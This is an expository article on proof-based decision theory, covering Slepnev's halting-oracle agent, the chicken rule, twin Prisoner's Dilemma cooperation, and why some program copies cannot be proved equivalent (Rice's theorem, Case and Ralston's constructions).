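# Copies an agent cannot prove to be copies: undecidable program equivalence in proof-based decision theory

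## What must a proof-searching agent prove before it treats another program as its copy?

In proof-based decision theory, the agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs about what follows from each option. Much of the early work was posted on the discussion forum LessWrong from 2010 on. It usually deals with worlds containing several programs that run the same reasoning, so that whatever one does, the others do too. An agent can benefit from this connection only if it can prove enough about it, and some true statements about programs can't be proved from the agent's axioms. Two programs may therefore behave identically without either being able to prove it.

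The standard example is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the twin version, B reasons just as A does, whereas in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma B could be anyone.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains that how A should play depends on what A counts as a consequence of its choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an action physically brings about. A's choice has no effect on the other room, so whatever B does, A gets one more by defecting (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). Both twins follow this argument and each gets 1. Under functional decision theory, A asks instead which output of its own decision procedure would be best. The twin runs the same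 procedure, so either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, and A does better by cooperating. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this second argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a version by Howard in which the players resemble two good students doing the same sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, that must agree on 6288 + 1048. In their example, we already know that both calculators do addition, just as the players in the dilemma know from the outset that they reason alike. A program that has only the source code of its world must work this out for itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies the same gap in functional decision theory, where an agent treats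 its twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own but would need something like a formal theory of logical causality to do so. Proof search is one attempt to supply that theory, by taking B's choice to follow from A's when there is a proof that it does.

### Theories and the limits of proof

A theory is a set of axioms and rules of proof whose theorems a program can list. T stands for the agent's theory, and T ⊢ s means that the statement s has a proof in T. Peano arithmetic, or PA, consists of the standard axioms for the natural numbers; it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there is no largest prime. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves everything PA proves about numbers and much more. Both theories can express statements about programs, because a fixed coding scheme turns any program text, and any record of a program's run, into a number (its Gödel number). "A() = C", which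 means that program A returns C, is therefore a statement of arithmetic.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves no false statement about numbers. Soundness is the stronger property. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

Proofs have code numbers too, so "s has a proof in PA" is itself a statement of arithmetic, written □s. If PA proves s, it also proves □s, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. For example, PA proves □(1 + 1 = 2). But PA cannot always prove that a statement has no proof, even when it has none. The consistency of PA is the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof, or ¬□(0 = 1). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a consistent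 formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PA does not prove ¬□(0 = 1). ZFC does, because it proves that PA is sound, but ZFC does not prove its own consistency.

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so "T does not prove s" implies that T is consistent, no matter what s is. A consistent T containing PA therefore never proves, of any statement, that T fails to prove it. This matters a great deal for agents that search for proofs.

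Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA ⊢ □s → s, then PA ⊢ s. PA therefore proves □s → s, "if s has a proof in PA, then s", only when it also proves s itself. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to □H has a proof, and his theorem implies that it does. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where s is 0 = 1. In that case □s → s amounts to the consistency of PA, so PA could prove its own consistency only if it also proved 0 = 1.

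The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compare the proof of Löb's theorem to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, built on the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Replacing truth with provability makes the argument valid. The proof assumes that PA proves □s → s. A standard construction gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → s. Inside PA, if S is provable, then so are □S → s and □S, and therefore s. This gives □S → □s, which combines with the assumption □s → s to give □S → s. Since this is equivalent to S, PA proves S. It therefore also proves □S, and from □S and □S → s it proves s.

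### The agent with a halting oracle

The agent that makes the question of copies precise comes from Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, who credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory.) In this model the whole decision problem is a program U(), the world program, which takes no input and returns the agent's payoff. The agent A() is a part of U(), and A has access to the source code of both. For the twin game the world program is short:

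```
def U():
    if A() == C and B() == C: return 2
    if A() == D and B() == D: return 1
    if A() == D and B() == C: return 3
    if A() == C and B() == D: return 0
```

The agent then proceeds in three steps.

1. For each action a in turn, A checks whether T ⊢ A() ≠ a. If so, it returns a at once.
2. For each action a, A looks for a number u such that T ⊢ A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, A breaks down and returns nothing.
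3. A returns the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. Nesov calls a provable conditional like the one in step 2 a moral argument. A's code can refer to A itself because a program can contain a description of its own text, which programmers call quining.

Steps 1 and 2 require A to find out whether a statement has a proof, which no ordinary program can do in general. A therefore has a halting oracle, an imagined device that reports whether a given program halts. A checks whether T ⊢ s by querying the oracle about a program that lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds s. One reader objected that a halting oracle cannot answer questions about programs that themselves use the oracle, as A and U do. Slepnev replied that A only queries it about whether an ordinary proof search halts. The statements being searched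 for are about programs with an oracle, but T needs very few assumptions about the oracle, perhaps only that it gives the same answer to the same question.

Nobody could build this agent, but the idealization has the advantage that time doesn't matter. If a proof exists, A finds it, however long it is. In an earlier version, described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Slepnev had the agent search ordinary proofs up to a maximum length. He came to dislike that limit because it was an arbitrary constant that nothing in the world program determines.

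### Why the chicken rule is there

The agent returns an action if it proves that it will not take that action, a perverse-looking rule that guards against misleading moral arguments. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so if T ⊢ A() ≠ C, then T proves "A() = C → U() = u" for every number u. Every possible moral argument about cooperating then becomes provable.

If an agent lacks step 1 and T proves that it will defect against its twin, its search might first find A() = C → U() = 0. It then compares this with A() = D → U() = 1 and defects. Both statements are true, and the conditional about cooperating is true because the agent defects. The agent still gets 1 when it could have had 2.

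Slepnev distinguishes "silly" conditionals of this sort from "serious" ones and concedes that nobody could say exactly how they differ. Readers suggested rejecting a conditional whenever the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent. Slepnev replied that a maliciously designed formal system can defeat this test by making some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was that the agent act at random with some tiny probability, so that no action is ever strictly impossible. But copies that draw their random numbers independently no longer always act alike. To keep them in step, one would have to assume that their draws agree, which Slepnev thought unrealistic for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

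The chicken rule makes it unnecessary to sort the conditionals. If T proves that A will not take some action, A takes the first such action it checks, so T has proved a falsehood. A sound T never does that, so it proves neither A() ≠ C nor A() ≠ D, and A never has to apply the rule. T therefore does not prove the empty conditionals that would follow from either statement.

The argument needs a weaker assumption than soundness. In the comments, Slepnev and a reader worked out that if the rule fires for the first action on A's list, T must be inconsistent, and if it fires for the second, T together with the axiom "T is consistent" must be inconsistent. If T is PA and there are two actions, the rule therefore never fires as long as PA+1 (PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent) is consistent. T itself cannot prove that the rule never fires, since this would mean proving that T fails to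 prove something.

### The twin game

Now let A play the twin game, and suppose T ⊢ A() = B(). From the text of U alone, T proves that mutual cooperation returns 2 and mutual defection returns 1. Putting A() in place of B() gives one moral argument for each action:

T ⊢ A() = C → U() = 2

T ⊢ A() = D → U() = 1

The search cannot also prove a statement with a rival value, such as A() = C → U() = 3. Together with the first line, that would give A() = C → 2 = 3, so T would prove A() ≠ C, which a sound T does not. A can therefore find only the values 2 and 1, so it compares them and cooperates. Since T is sound, A() = B() is true as well as provable, so B also cooperates and the payoff is 2.

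In this argument T proves that A and B act alike without proving how either acts. If T ⊢ A() = C, then T ⊢ A() ≠ D, and step 1 would have made A defect. The argument itself does establish what A does, which led one of Slepnev's readers to conclude that the reasoning must be unsound. There is no contradiction, because the agent searches for proofs in T, while the person analysing the agent assumes T is sound and so works in a stronger theory. If A uses PA, the analysis can be done in ZFC.

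The derivation also doesn't use Löb's theorem. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) wrote a version of this agent as a formula of PA and had it play against itself, with the two players differing only in an index that tells them apart. Nisan's first proof of mutual cooperation used Löb's theorem. Slepnev objected that a properly symmetric agent should not need it, and Nisan later posted a proof without it. The decisive step in that proof is that the two players' actions are provably equal.

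A provable equality is also necessary for A to cooperate here. Cooperating returns 2 or 0 and defecting returns 3 or 1, so cooperating is better only when it returns 2 and defecting returns 1. The table lists the simple connections between B and A that T might prove.

| What T proves about B | Value found for C | Value found for D | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B() = A() | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
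| B() = C | 2 | 3 | defect |
| B() = D | 0 | 1 | defect |
| B() is the opposite of A() | 0 | 3 | defect |

So A cooperates exactly when T proves both that B cooperates if A does and that B defects if A does. This is weaker than a proof that B is a copy of A. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every input, and a copy of A is any program equivalent to A, however it is written. A proof of equivalence would immediately give A() = B(), but for a single game it is enough that the two actions are equal.

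### Finding a copy that nobody has pointed out

None of the agent's three steps refers to copies. A receives the source code of U, but no list of the places where its own reasoning occurs there. Slepnev stressed in the discussion of his post that the agent has to find its copies in the world program, which need not be neatly divided into A and everything else.

The idea goes back to Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). Nesov observed that a world program without inputs has a fixed output, so the agent must work out how that output depends on its decision. Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 into a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Nesov's predictor can be a program, agent2(), that computes the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. Anyone who treats only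 the visible call to agent() as under the agent's control will hold the prediction fixed and conclude that taking both boxes is better.

A would also go wrong in the twin game if it replaced the call A() in the world program first with C and then with D, ran both versions, and kept the better action. B() would return the same action in both runs, so defecting would come out one point ahead, as in the causal decision theorist's argument. When a reader asked what proof search adds to such substitution, Slepnev answered that it adds little if every call to the agent is explicit, but that it makes a difference when the world contains a second program that provably returns the same value. The same discussion considers a more extreme case, in which the world program contains agent1() and agent2() while the agent's own text is agent3(), so the agent does not occur in its world. If the agent can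 prove that both programs are equivalent to agent3(), it decides just as before.

Rewriting a copy therefore does no harm as long as the equality stays provable. Someone may rename the variables in A, insert a calculation whose result is never used, or translate the program into another language. Each change lengthens the proof that the result is the same, but length doesn't matter to an agent with an oracle. Even if someone scrambles the world program itself, A finds the same moral arguments and takes the same action, as long as T proves the scrambled version equivalent to the original.

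A program that compares source text fares much worse. Howard and McAfee each described a player that cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It never ends up as the lone cooperator with a payoff of 0, because it cooperates only with a program that is bound to do the same. But even a trivial difference in wording makes it defect. Two CliqueBots that code programs as numbers in different ways defect against each other and get 1 each. One could give CliqueBot a list of approved texts, but then someone would have to work out beforehand which programs are alike, and CliqueBot would do none of that reasoning itself. Barasz and colleagues wanted players that do some of it, such as FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

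Provable equality is a much looser test than identical text, but a true copy might still fail it. Slepnev claimed only that the agent's choice was optimal relative to its formal system. A's search cannot use anything that T does not prove, and Slepnev's claim for the Prisoner's Dilemma covered only identical agents. In a comment under the post, Nesov mentioned that one could replace A with a program that T cannot prove equivalent to A, although a stronger theory can. If B is such a program, what does A do when A() = B() is true but T does not prove it?

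## When can two programs behave alike without this being provable?

Slepnev's agent cooperates with its twin only if T proves that the two act alike. If A and B are ordinary programs that halt, and they take the same action in one game, T can always prove this. But T may be unable to prove that they give the same result on every input, even when they do.

### Finished runs

If A and B are ordinary programs without input or oracle, and both halt and return C, then PA proves A() = B(). This follows from a lemma proved in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016), which says that whenever a program halts, PA proves what it returns. For example, if A returns C after 5,000 steps, checking this is a finite calculation. PA proves the result of every finite calculation, so it proves that A returns C within 5,000 steps, and therefore that A() = C. PA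 proves B() = C in the same way. If both programs halt but return different outputs, PA proves A() ≠ B().

Such a proof does not require understanding why the programs agree. One can run both, write down what happened and translate the record into PA. This works even if B is the single line "return C" and A spends an hour factoring numbers before it cooperates.

A finished run covers only one input, however. FairBot takes its opponent's source code as input, so a copy of FairBot has to treat every possible opponent as FairBot does, though it may use a different method. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) gives the example of two programs that find the lowest-weight way to connect the points of a network, one by an efficient method and the other by trying every possibility. They are equivalent, but no number of finished runs would establish this for all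 networks.

### Rice's theorem

No program can read the texts of any two programs and always determine whether they are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 and which states that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property of programs. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, calls a property semantic if equivalent programs always share it, and non-trivial if some program has it and some program lacks it. Being equivalent to A is such a property. Containing a certain character is a syntactic property, because it depends only on the program's text, and *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that the argument does not apply to syntactic properties. CliqueBot's test for identical source code is also syntactic, which is why CliqueBot can always complete it.

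To prove the theorem, suppose that a program D decides some non-trivial semantic property. Pick a program p that has the property and a program q that lacks it. Write a program r that uses quining to pass its own text to D. If D answers that r has the property, r then behaves exactly like q; if D answers that r lacks it, r behaves exactly like p. D's answer about r is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, derives the theorem from Stephen Kleene's fixed-point theorem, by which any mechanical way of changing programs turns some program into an equivalent one.

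Much like the chicken rule, the program r waits for a verdict about itself and then makes the verdict false. The theorem covers the property of halting on the input 0, so no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide in general whether a given program halts.

Brossard's own proof of undecidability uses programs that, unlike the contrived r, do not examine themselves. For each polynomial equation with integer coefficients, Brossard writes two programs that search for a solution in natural numbers. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like p and the second like q. If there is none, both search forever, which makes them equivalent. A program that decided the property would therefore give different answers about the two exactly when the equation has a solution. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970,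 completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

### Two programs that always halt

Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, and it can fail for a narrower class. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, points out that it is false for primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops with a number of rounds settled in advance. Such a program always halts, so one can find out whether it returns 0 on the input 0 by running it. But equivalence is undecidable even here. Let M be any program without input, and consider this pair:

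```
def f(n):
    return 0

def g(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted: return 1
    else: return 0
```

Both programs halt on every input, because g abandons M after n steps. If M never halts, g always returns 0. If M halts after 900 steps, f and g agree on every input below 900 and disagree from 900 on. So f and g are equivalent exactly when M never halts, and a program that decided their equivalence for every M would solve the halting problem. Matos uses nearly the same pair to show how hard equivalence is for primitive recursive functions.

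A single disagreement refutes the equivalence, but confirming the equivalence can be very hard. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers with aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ and k > 2. M never halts, by Fermat's Last Theorem, so f and g are equivalent, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

Restricting the agents to fast programs would not help. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (Ianovski, Miller and colleagues, 2013) considers programs with a built-in counter that stops them after a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. Deciding whether two of these are equivalent is still as hard as the halting problem. Such a program can run a slow calculation if the input is padded with enough ones, because the step limit grows with the input's length. The program checks the padding and returns 0 if it is wrong.

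### From undecidability to unprovability

If a question is undecidable, no single program answers it correctly in every case. A statement is unprovable in a particular theory if that theory contains no proof of it. Undecidability and unprovability are connected because a program can search through all the proofs of a theory.

Suppose that T is sound and proves f and g equivalent whenever they are. Given any M, one could then run two searches side by side, taking a step of each in turn:

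1. Go through the theorems of T, looking for the statement that f and g are equivalent.
2. Compute g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, looking for a 1.

If M halts, the second search ends. The first does not, because the statement is false and T is sound. If M never halts, the second search never ends, but f and g are equivalent, so by assumption the first search ends. Running both searches would therefore decide whether M halts. No program can do this for every M, so the assumption must be wrong. For some M that never halts, f and g are equivalent and T does not prove it. Levin derives Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the same kind of search, looking for a proof or a refutation of each statement.

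There are infinitely many such M. If there were finitely many, the program that runs the two searches could include a list of them, and it would again decide the halting problem. If T contains PA, the argument only needs T to be consistent, not sound. If T proved a false equivalence, f and g would disagree on some input, and PA would prove the disagreement from the two finished runs. T would then prove it too, and so be inconsistent.

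Suppose T is PA and M is one of these programs. PA proves g(0) = 0, g(1) = 0 and every other individual case, because a finite computation verifies each one, but it does not prove that g(n) = 0 for every n. An agent that reasons in PA could therefore check that f and g agree on any input it chose, but could not prove that they are equivalent.

### Programs that may run forever

When programs may run forever on some inputs, they are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs when they do. A difference can then be as hard to confirm as equivalence. Suppose one program has returned 0 on input 7 while the other is still running after a million steps. They may differ, but the second may also return 0 at the next step.

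Logicians rank such questions by the form of the statement that answers them. In the classes below, Σ marks statements that begin with "there is" and Π marks those that begin with "for every". The subscript is the number of alternating blocks of these phrases.

| Question | What "yes" means | Class | Can a search confirm "yes"? | Can a search confirm "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does M halt? | There is a step by which M has halted | Σ⁰₁ | yes | no |
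| Are two programs that always halt equivalent? | For every input, the outputs agree | Π⁰₁ | no | yes |
| Does a program halt on every input? | For every input, there is a step by which it has halted | Π⁰₂ | no | no |
| Are two programs that may run forever equivalent? | For every input on which either halts, there is a step by which both have halted with the same output | Π⁰₂ | no | no |

Each question is complete for its class, which means one can translate every other question in the class into it. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) gives this classification for the two questions about halting, and Matos proves it for the two about equivalence. For the last row, Matos translates the third question into the fourth. The translation turns a program h into a new program that runs h on its input and returns 0 if h halts. The new program is equivalent to f, which always returns 0, exactly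 when h halts on every input.

A halting oracle would settle the first two questions. If two programs always halt, one can test their equivalence by asking the oracle whether a search for an input on which they disagree would ever end. If the programs may run forever, the oracle lets one compare them input by input, but the comparison never ends if they are equivalent. Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle and could ask it whether f and g ever disagree, but the agent's three steps use the oracle only to find out what T proves. The agent misses the equivalence of a pair like f and g only because it acts on proofs alone.

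Doubrovinski uses the stronger fact that no program can list every program equivalent to a given program p without also listing some that are not. This follows from the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalization of Rice's theorem. Roughly, a listing program must add each entry after a finite time, when it has evidence about only finitely many inputs, and a program that matches p on those inputs may still differ from it on others.

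By contrast, a program can easily list everything that T proves equivalent to p, by going through T's theorems. If T is sound, this list contains only copies of p, so it must leave some out. Every program therefore has copies that T does not prove to be copies. Like the argument from the halting problem, this one does not identify any particular copy, but for any given program, Case and Ralston construct two candidates, at least one of which is such a copy.

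### Rewritings that remain provable

Many ways of rewriting a program still leave it provably equivalent to the original. For example, Case and Ralston describe padding a program by repeating its last instruction, and PA proves that the padded version is equivalent to the original, whatever the original was.

They also prove that no mechanical method of rewriting turns every program into an unprovable copy of itself. For any such method R, there is a program p that applies R to its own text and then runs the resulting program on whatever input p received. PA proves from the text of p that p behaves the same as the program R produces from it. Because R halts on p, PA also proves which program that is, and therefore proves that this program is equivalent to p. Someone hiding copies from a proof-searching agent could not rely on one scrambling method to work for every program.

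The agent can't rely on a fixed set of rewriting rules either. A rule is safe if it turns every program into an equivalent one, as padding does. Given any finite set of safe rules, a program can list everything that results from applying them to p, in any order and any number of times. By Doubrovinski's argument, some programs equivalent to p are not on this list. Doubrovinski uses this to define a distance between equivalent programs, which is large if every chain of safe rules from one to the other includes a complicated rule. Among the programs equivalent to p, this distance has no upper limit.

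Doubrovinski illustrates the problem with a program that has two halves and a switch that determines which half runs. Editing the idle half never changes the program's behavior, so one can replace it piece by piece with any code. Flipping the switch afterwards preserves the behavior only if the two halves are equivalent, and no general rule can check whether they are.

### Agents with an oracle

A finished run yields a proof because PA can verify every step of it. PA can't always do this for Slepnev's agent, because one of the agent's steps may be the oracle's answer that some program never halts. PA can confirm an answer that a program halts from that program's finished run, but a program that never halts has no finished run, and the oracle's answer may be true but unprovable.

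The agent A gets past the chicken rule only if T proves neither A() ≠ C nor A() ≠ D. A consistent T cannot prove that neither statement is provable in T, so no proof in T can follow A's steps all the way to its decision.

As a result, A and another program may take the same action in a single game without T proving it. Let A play the twin game, in which it cooperates, and let K be a program that returns C. Then A() = K() is true, but if T proved it, T would also prove A() = C, because T proves K() = C. The chicken rule ensures that a sound T never proves A() = C, so T does not prove A() = K() either. T can still prove that A acts as its twin does, because that proof leaves open which action the twins take.

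Slepnev considered this an advantage of the oracle. If the world were an ordinary program that halts, a finished run would prove which action the agent takes, and every misleading conditional about the other action would also be provable. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* says that with the oracle, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". But the oracle also rules out the simplest way to prove that two players act alike, which is to run both and compare. The proof has to rely on how the two programs work, and if they are written differently, T may have no such proof.

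Agents without an oracle have a different difficulty, because they must stop searching at some point. PA proves which action such an agent takes, but the proof from the finished run records the agent's whole search, so the agent cannot find it while still searching. It needs a shorter proof that its twin acts alike, and it may stop before it finds one. Two programs can thus behave alike without this being provable when the claim covers all inputs, when it concerns the actions of oracle agents, or when the proof must fit within a length limit.

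## Does every agent have a copy that it cannot prove to be one?

Every program has copies that T does not prove to be copies. Case and Ralston construct two candidates for such a copy. If an agent halts on every input, the first candidate is always such a copy.

Their theorem covers any sound T that contains PA, such as PA itself, ZFC, or ZFC with further axioms about very large infinite sets. For every program p there is a program q with these properties:

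- q is equivalent to p.
- T does not prove that q is equivalent to p.
- The length of q is at most d times the length of p.
- The running time of q on an input x is at most c times the sum of p's running time on x, the length of p and the length of x.

The constants c and d are small and the same for every p, and the length of x is its number of binary digits. So a copy can be nearly as short and as fast as the original even though T cannot prove that it is a copy. Sachse-Åkerlind (1983), in *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory*, had concluded that the more two algorithms differ in complexity, the less can be proved about how they are related. Case and Ralston's bounds show that a proof may not exist even when the difference is small.

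### The two constructions

Both programs put a short test in front of p, and both use quining to refer to their own text.

```
def q1(x):
    search for x steps for a T-proof that q1 is equivalent to p
    if the search found one: return p(x) + 1
    else: return p(x)

def q2(x):
    search for x steps for a T-proof that q2 is equivalent to p
    if the search found one: return 0
    else: return p(x)
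```

Implemented literally, the test would be very slow, since an input with 100 decimal digits could require up to 10¹⁰⁰ search steps. Case and Ralston therefore slow the search's progress so that running it up to "step x" takes time proportional only to the number of digits in x. If T has a proof, the test still finds it, but at a larger input.

Suppose that p halts on infinitely many inputs. If T proves q1 equivalent to p, the search succeeds at some input n and at every input after n. Since p halts on some of these later inputs, q1 returns p(x) + 1 there instead of p(x). The two programs are then not equivalent, so T has proved a falsehood, which is impossible if T is sound. A sound T therefore has no such proof, so the search never succeeds, q1 always does what p does, and the two programs are equivalent.

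This argument fails if p halts on only finitely many inputs, because adding 1 has no effect where p gives no output. For example, if p runs forever on every input, q1 does too, whichever branch it takes, and PA can prove this. In such cases q2 works. If T proved q2 equivalent to p, q2 would return 0 on every input from some point on. It would then halt on infinitely many inputs, but p halts on only finitely many, so T would again have proved a falsehood.

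However, q2 can fail when p halts on infinitely many inputs. If p always returns 0, q2 returns 0 in both branches, and PA proves p and q2 equivalent.

### A copy that takes the other action

Now let A be an agent that receives a number x, such as the code number of its opponent's program, and returns C or D on every input. For the moment A is an ordinary program without an oracle. The first construction carries over if the copy switches to the other action instead of adding 1:

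```
def B(x):
    search for x steps for a T-proof that B is equivalent to A
    if the search found one: return the action that A(x) does not return
    else: return A(x)
```

Because A always halts, it is enough to assume that T is consistent. Suppose T proves that B is equivalent to A, and the search first finds the proof after a million steps. On the input 1,000,000, B then takes the action that A does not. Both runs finish, so PA proves that the two actions differ, and so does T. But T also proves that B and A agree on every input, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof that B is equivalent to A. The search then fails at every x, so B(x) = A(x) for every x, and B is a copy of A.

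The branch in which B takes the other action never runs. Like the chicken rule, it matters only because of what would follow if a particular proof existed in T.

B is easy to understand. It contains the whole text of A, preceded by one test, and a reader who trusts T sees at once that the test never succeeds. Case and Ralston contrast their programs with entries to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, which do simple things in ways that other programmers can hardly follow.

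Nearly all of this reasoning can be carried out within T. Suppose T proves that A always halts. Then T also proves "B is equivalent to A if and only if T does not prove them equivalent". The statement "B is equivalent to A" therefore works like Gödel's sentence "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that every sentence of this kind is provably equivalent to the consistency statement. So T proves "if T is consistent, B is equivalent to A". The only step T is missing is a proof of its own consistency, which it can't provide.

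B runs a test that A does not, so one might object that B isn't really the same as A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this difference doesn't matter, because the payoffs depend only on the players' actions. Case and Ralston consider the objection in connection with a claim by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam held that the short and fast definitions of a grammatical formula in propositional logic, if they parallel the definition of truth, are so similar that they amount to an intrinsic grammar. Case and Ralston add their test to a program based on such a definition. The new program is just as good a definition, but T does not prove that it accepts the same formulas as the original, which they regard as a reason to doubt Putnam's claim. They concede that the two programs differ slightly in how they work.

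### Adding B to a list does not help

Padding B gives infinitely many copies of A of this kind. PA proves that each padded version is equivalent to B, so if T proved one of them equivalent to A, it would also prove B equivalent to A.

Giving the agent a list of approved copies that includes B does not solve the problem. For any finite list of copies of A, one can write another program that searches for a proof that it is equivalent to A or to any program on the list. If it finds one, it takes the action A does not take. By the same argument, this program is a copy of A, and T does not prove it equivalent to A or to anything on the list.

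Sachse-Åkerlind defines a program's provable equivalence class as the set of all programs that T proves equivalent to it. The copies of A fall into infinitely many such classes, and what T can prove about a copy depends on its class. For example, let A be the program that always cooperates. T proves that A cooperates on every input. It does not prove this about B, a copy outside A's class, because that would amount to proving B equivalent to A. Sachse-Åkerlind found the same for properties concerning how fast a function can be computed. Even when a function has such a property, one can define the function by an algorithm from which the property is not provable.

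### Why the recipe does not work for every program

A mechanical procedure turns A into B for every agent A that halts on every input. But Case and Ralston proved that no such procedure works for every program, using a program that applies the procedure to its own text.

Applying their argument to the first construction shows that there is no conflict. The program p computes the text of q1 from its own text and then runs q1 on its input x. But q1 runs p on x in both of its branches, so the two programs keep running each other and neither ever halts. PA does prove them equivalent, so the construction fails, but only for a program that never takes any action.

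If p instead applies the second construction to itself, it runs q2. PA proves p and q2 equivalent, so the search in q2 succeeds from some input on, and both programs return 0 from there. This p halts on infinitely many inputs, the case q2 does not cover, but the first construction does give a copy of p that PA cannot prove equivalent to it.

So each construction fails only where the other works. A single procedure would have to find out whether p halts on infinitely many inputs, and by Rice's theorem no program can always do this. Someone who wants an unprovable copy of an arbitrary program can write two candidates but may not know which one to use. The choice is easy for an agent whose design guarantees that it halts, for example because it stops searching after a fixed number of steps.

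Case and Ralston's result applies even to procedures that change what a program does. For any procedure that turns programs into programs, T proves some program equivalent to its own transformed version. The same is not true of statements, if two statements count as equivalent when PA proves that they are, because a consistent theory never proves a statement equivalent to its own negation. Negation is therefore an example of what *Calibrating word problems of groups via the complexity of equivalence relations* (2016) calls a diagonal function, a computable rule that turns every item into one not equivalent to it.

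No mechanical change alters the behavior of every program, whereas negation changes the truth value of every statement. For instance, adding 1 to the output makes no difference to a program that never returns anything. But for agents that always return C or D, swapping the two actions always changes the behavior, and B uses this swap.

### A language in which every copy is unprovable

Which equivalences T can prove also depends on how one describes the programming language. Case and Ralston define a language in which T proves no two differently written programs equivalent. In their definition, one program V acts as the interpreter, meaning that it takes the text of any program p and an input x and determines what p returns on x:

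```
def V(p, x):
    search for x steps for a T-proof that, when V runs them,
        two differently written programs are equivalent
    if the search found one: return the code number of p
    else: run p on x in the ordinary way
```

Suppose T proved that there are two such programs. Then every program would return its own code number from some input on, so no two programs would be equivalent, and T would have proved a falsehood. The search therefore never succeeds, and V runs every program exactly as an ordinary interpreter does. T also can't prove any particular pair equivalent, since it would then prove that such a pair exists.

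In this language, T proves a program equivalent only to itself, so an agent looking for provable copies would do no better than CliqueBot, which compares program texts. Even padding any program produces a copy that T cannot prove equivalent to the original, although padding does not change what the program does.

Case and Ralston do not contradict their own theorem, even though padding is a single mechanical procedure. The theorem is about the language as ordinarily described, and T does not prove that V agrees with the ordinary interpreter. To carry over the theorem's proof, T would have to verify that the new language contains an interpreter for itself, a way of running one program on the output of another, and a way for programs to refer to their own text. Case and Ralston show that T cannot verify all three. In a further and much harder construction, PA does verify that the language has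 a way of running one program on the output of another, and T still proves no equivalence between different texts.

Unlike V, the interpreters of ordinary programming languages follow simple rules that don't depend on what T proves, and PA can prove general statements about how they run programs. For example, PA can prove that padding never changes what a program does, because Case and Ralston's Turing machines execute the first instruction that applies, so a repeated one never takes effect. An agent whose world program runs its players on an ordinary interpreter can therefore recognize many rewritten copies of itself. If the world program used V instead, the agent might recognize none of them, even though every player would act the same.

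### One input at a time

T does not prove that A and B agree on every input, but it proves that they agree on each particular input. On the input 1,000, B searches for 1,000 steps and finds nothing, which PA can verify because the calculation is finite. B is written to return whatever A returns in that case, so PA proves B(1000) = A(1000). The same argument works for any other number, although longer searches need longer proofs.

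Such a proof traces only the added test. It doesn't run A or establish which action A takes. This matters for Slepnev's agent, because it uses an oracle and PA may be unable to trace its run. If A is a version of that agent that takes an input, the test in B is still an ordinary calculation, so T still proves B(x) = A(x) for each individual x. But if T is sound, it does not prove that B is equivalent to A.

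As with the pair of programs built from the halting problem, T can't combine these separate proofs into one. *Pointwise provable equality and the failure of composition* (Lengyel, 2026) studies the difference between separate proofs and a single proof using a program f that tests for a contradiction in T. Given a number n, f runs forever if n is the code number of a T-proof of 0 = 1, and otherwise returns n. Since T is consistent, f always returns its input. T proves f(n) = n for each particular n, but it has no single proof covering every n, because T would then prove its own consistency.

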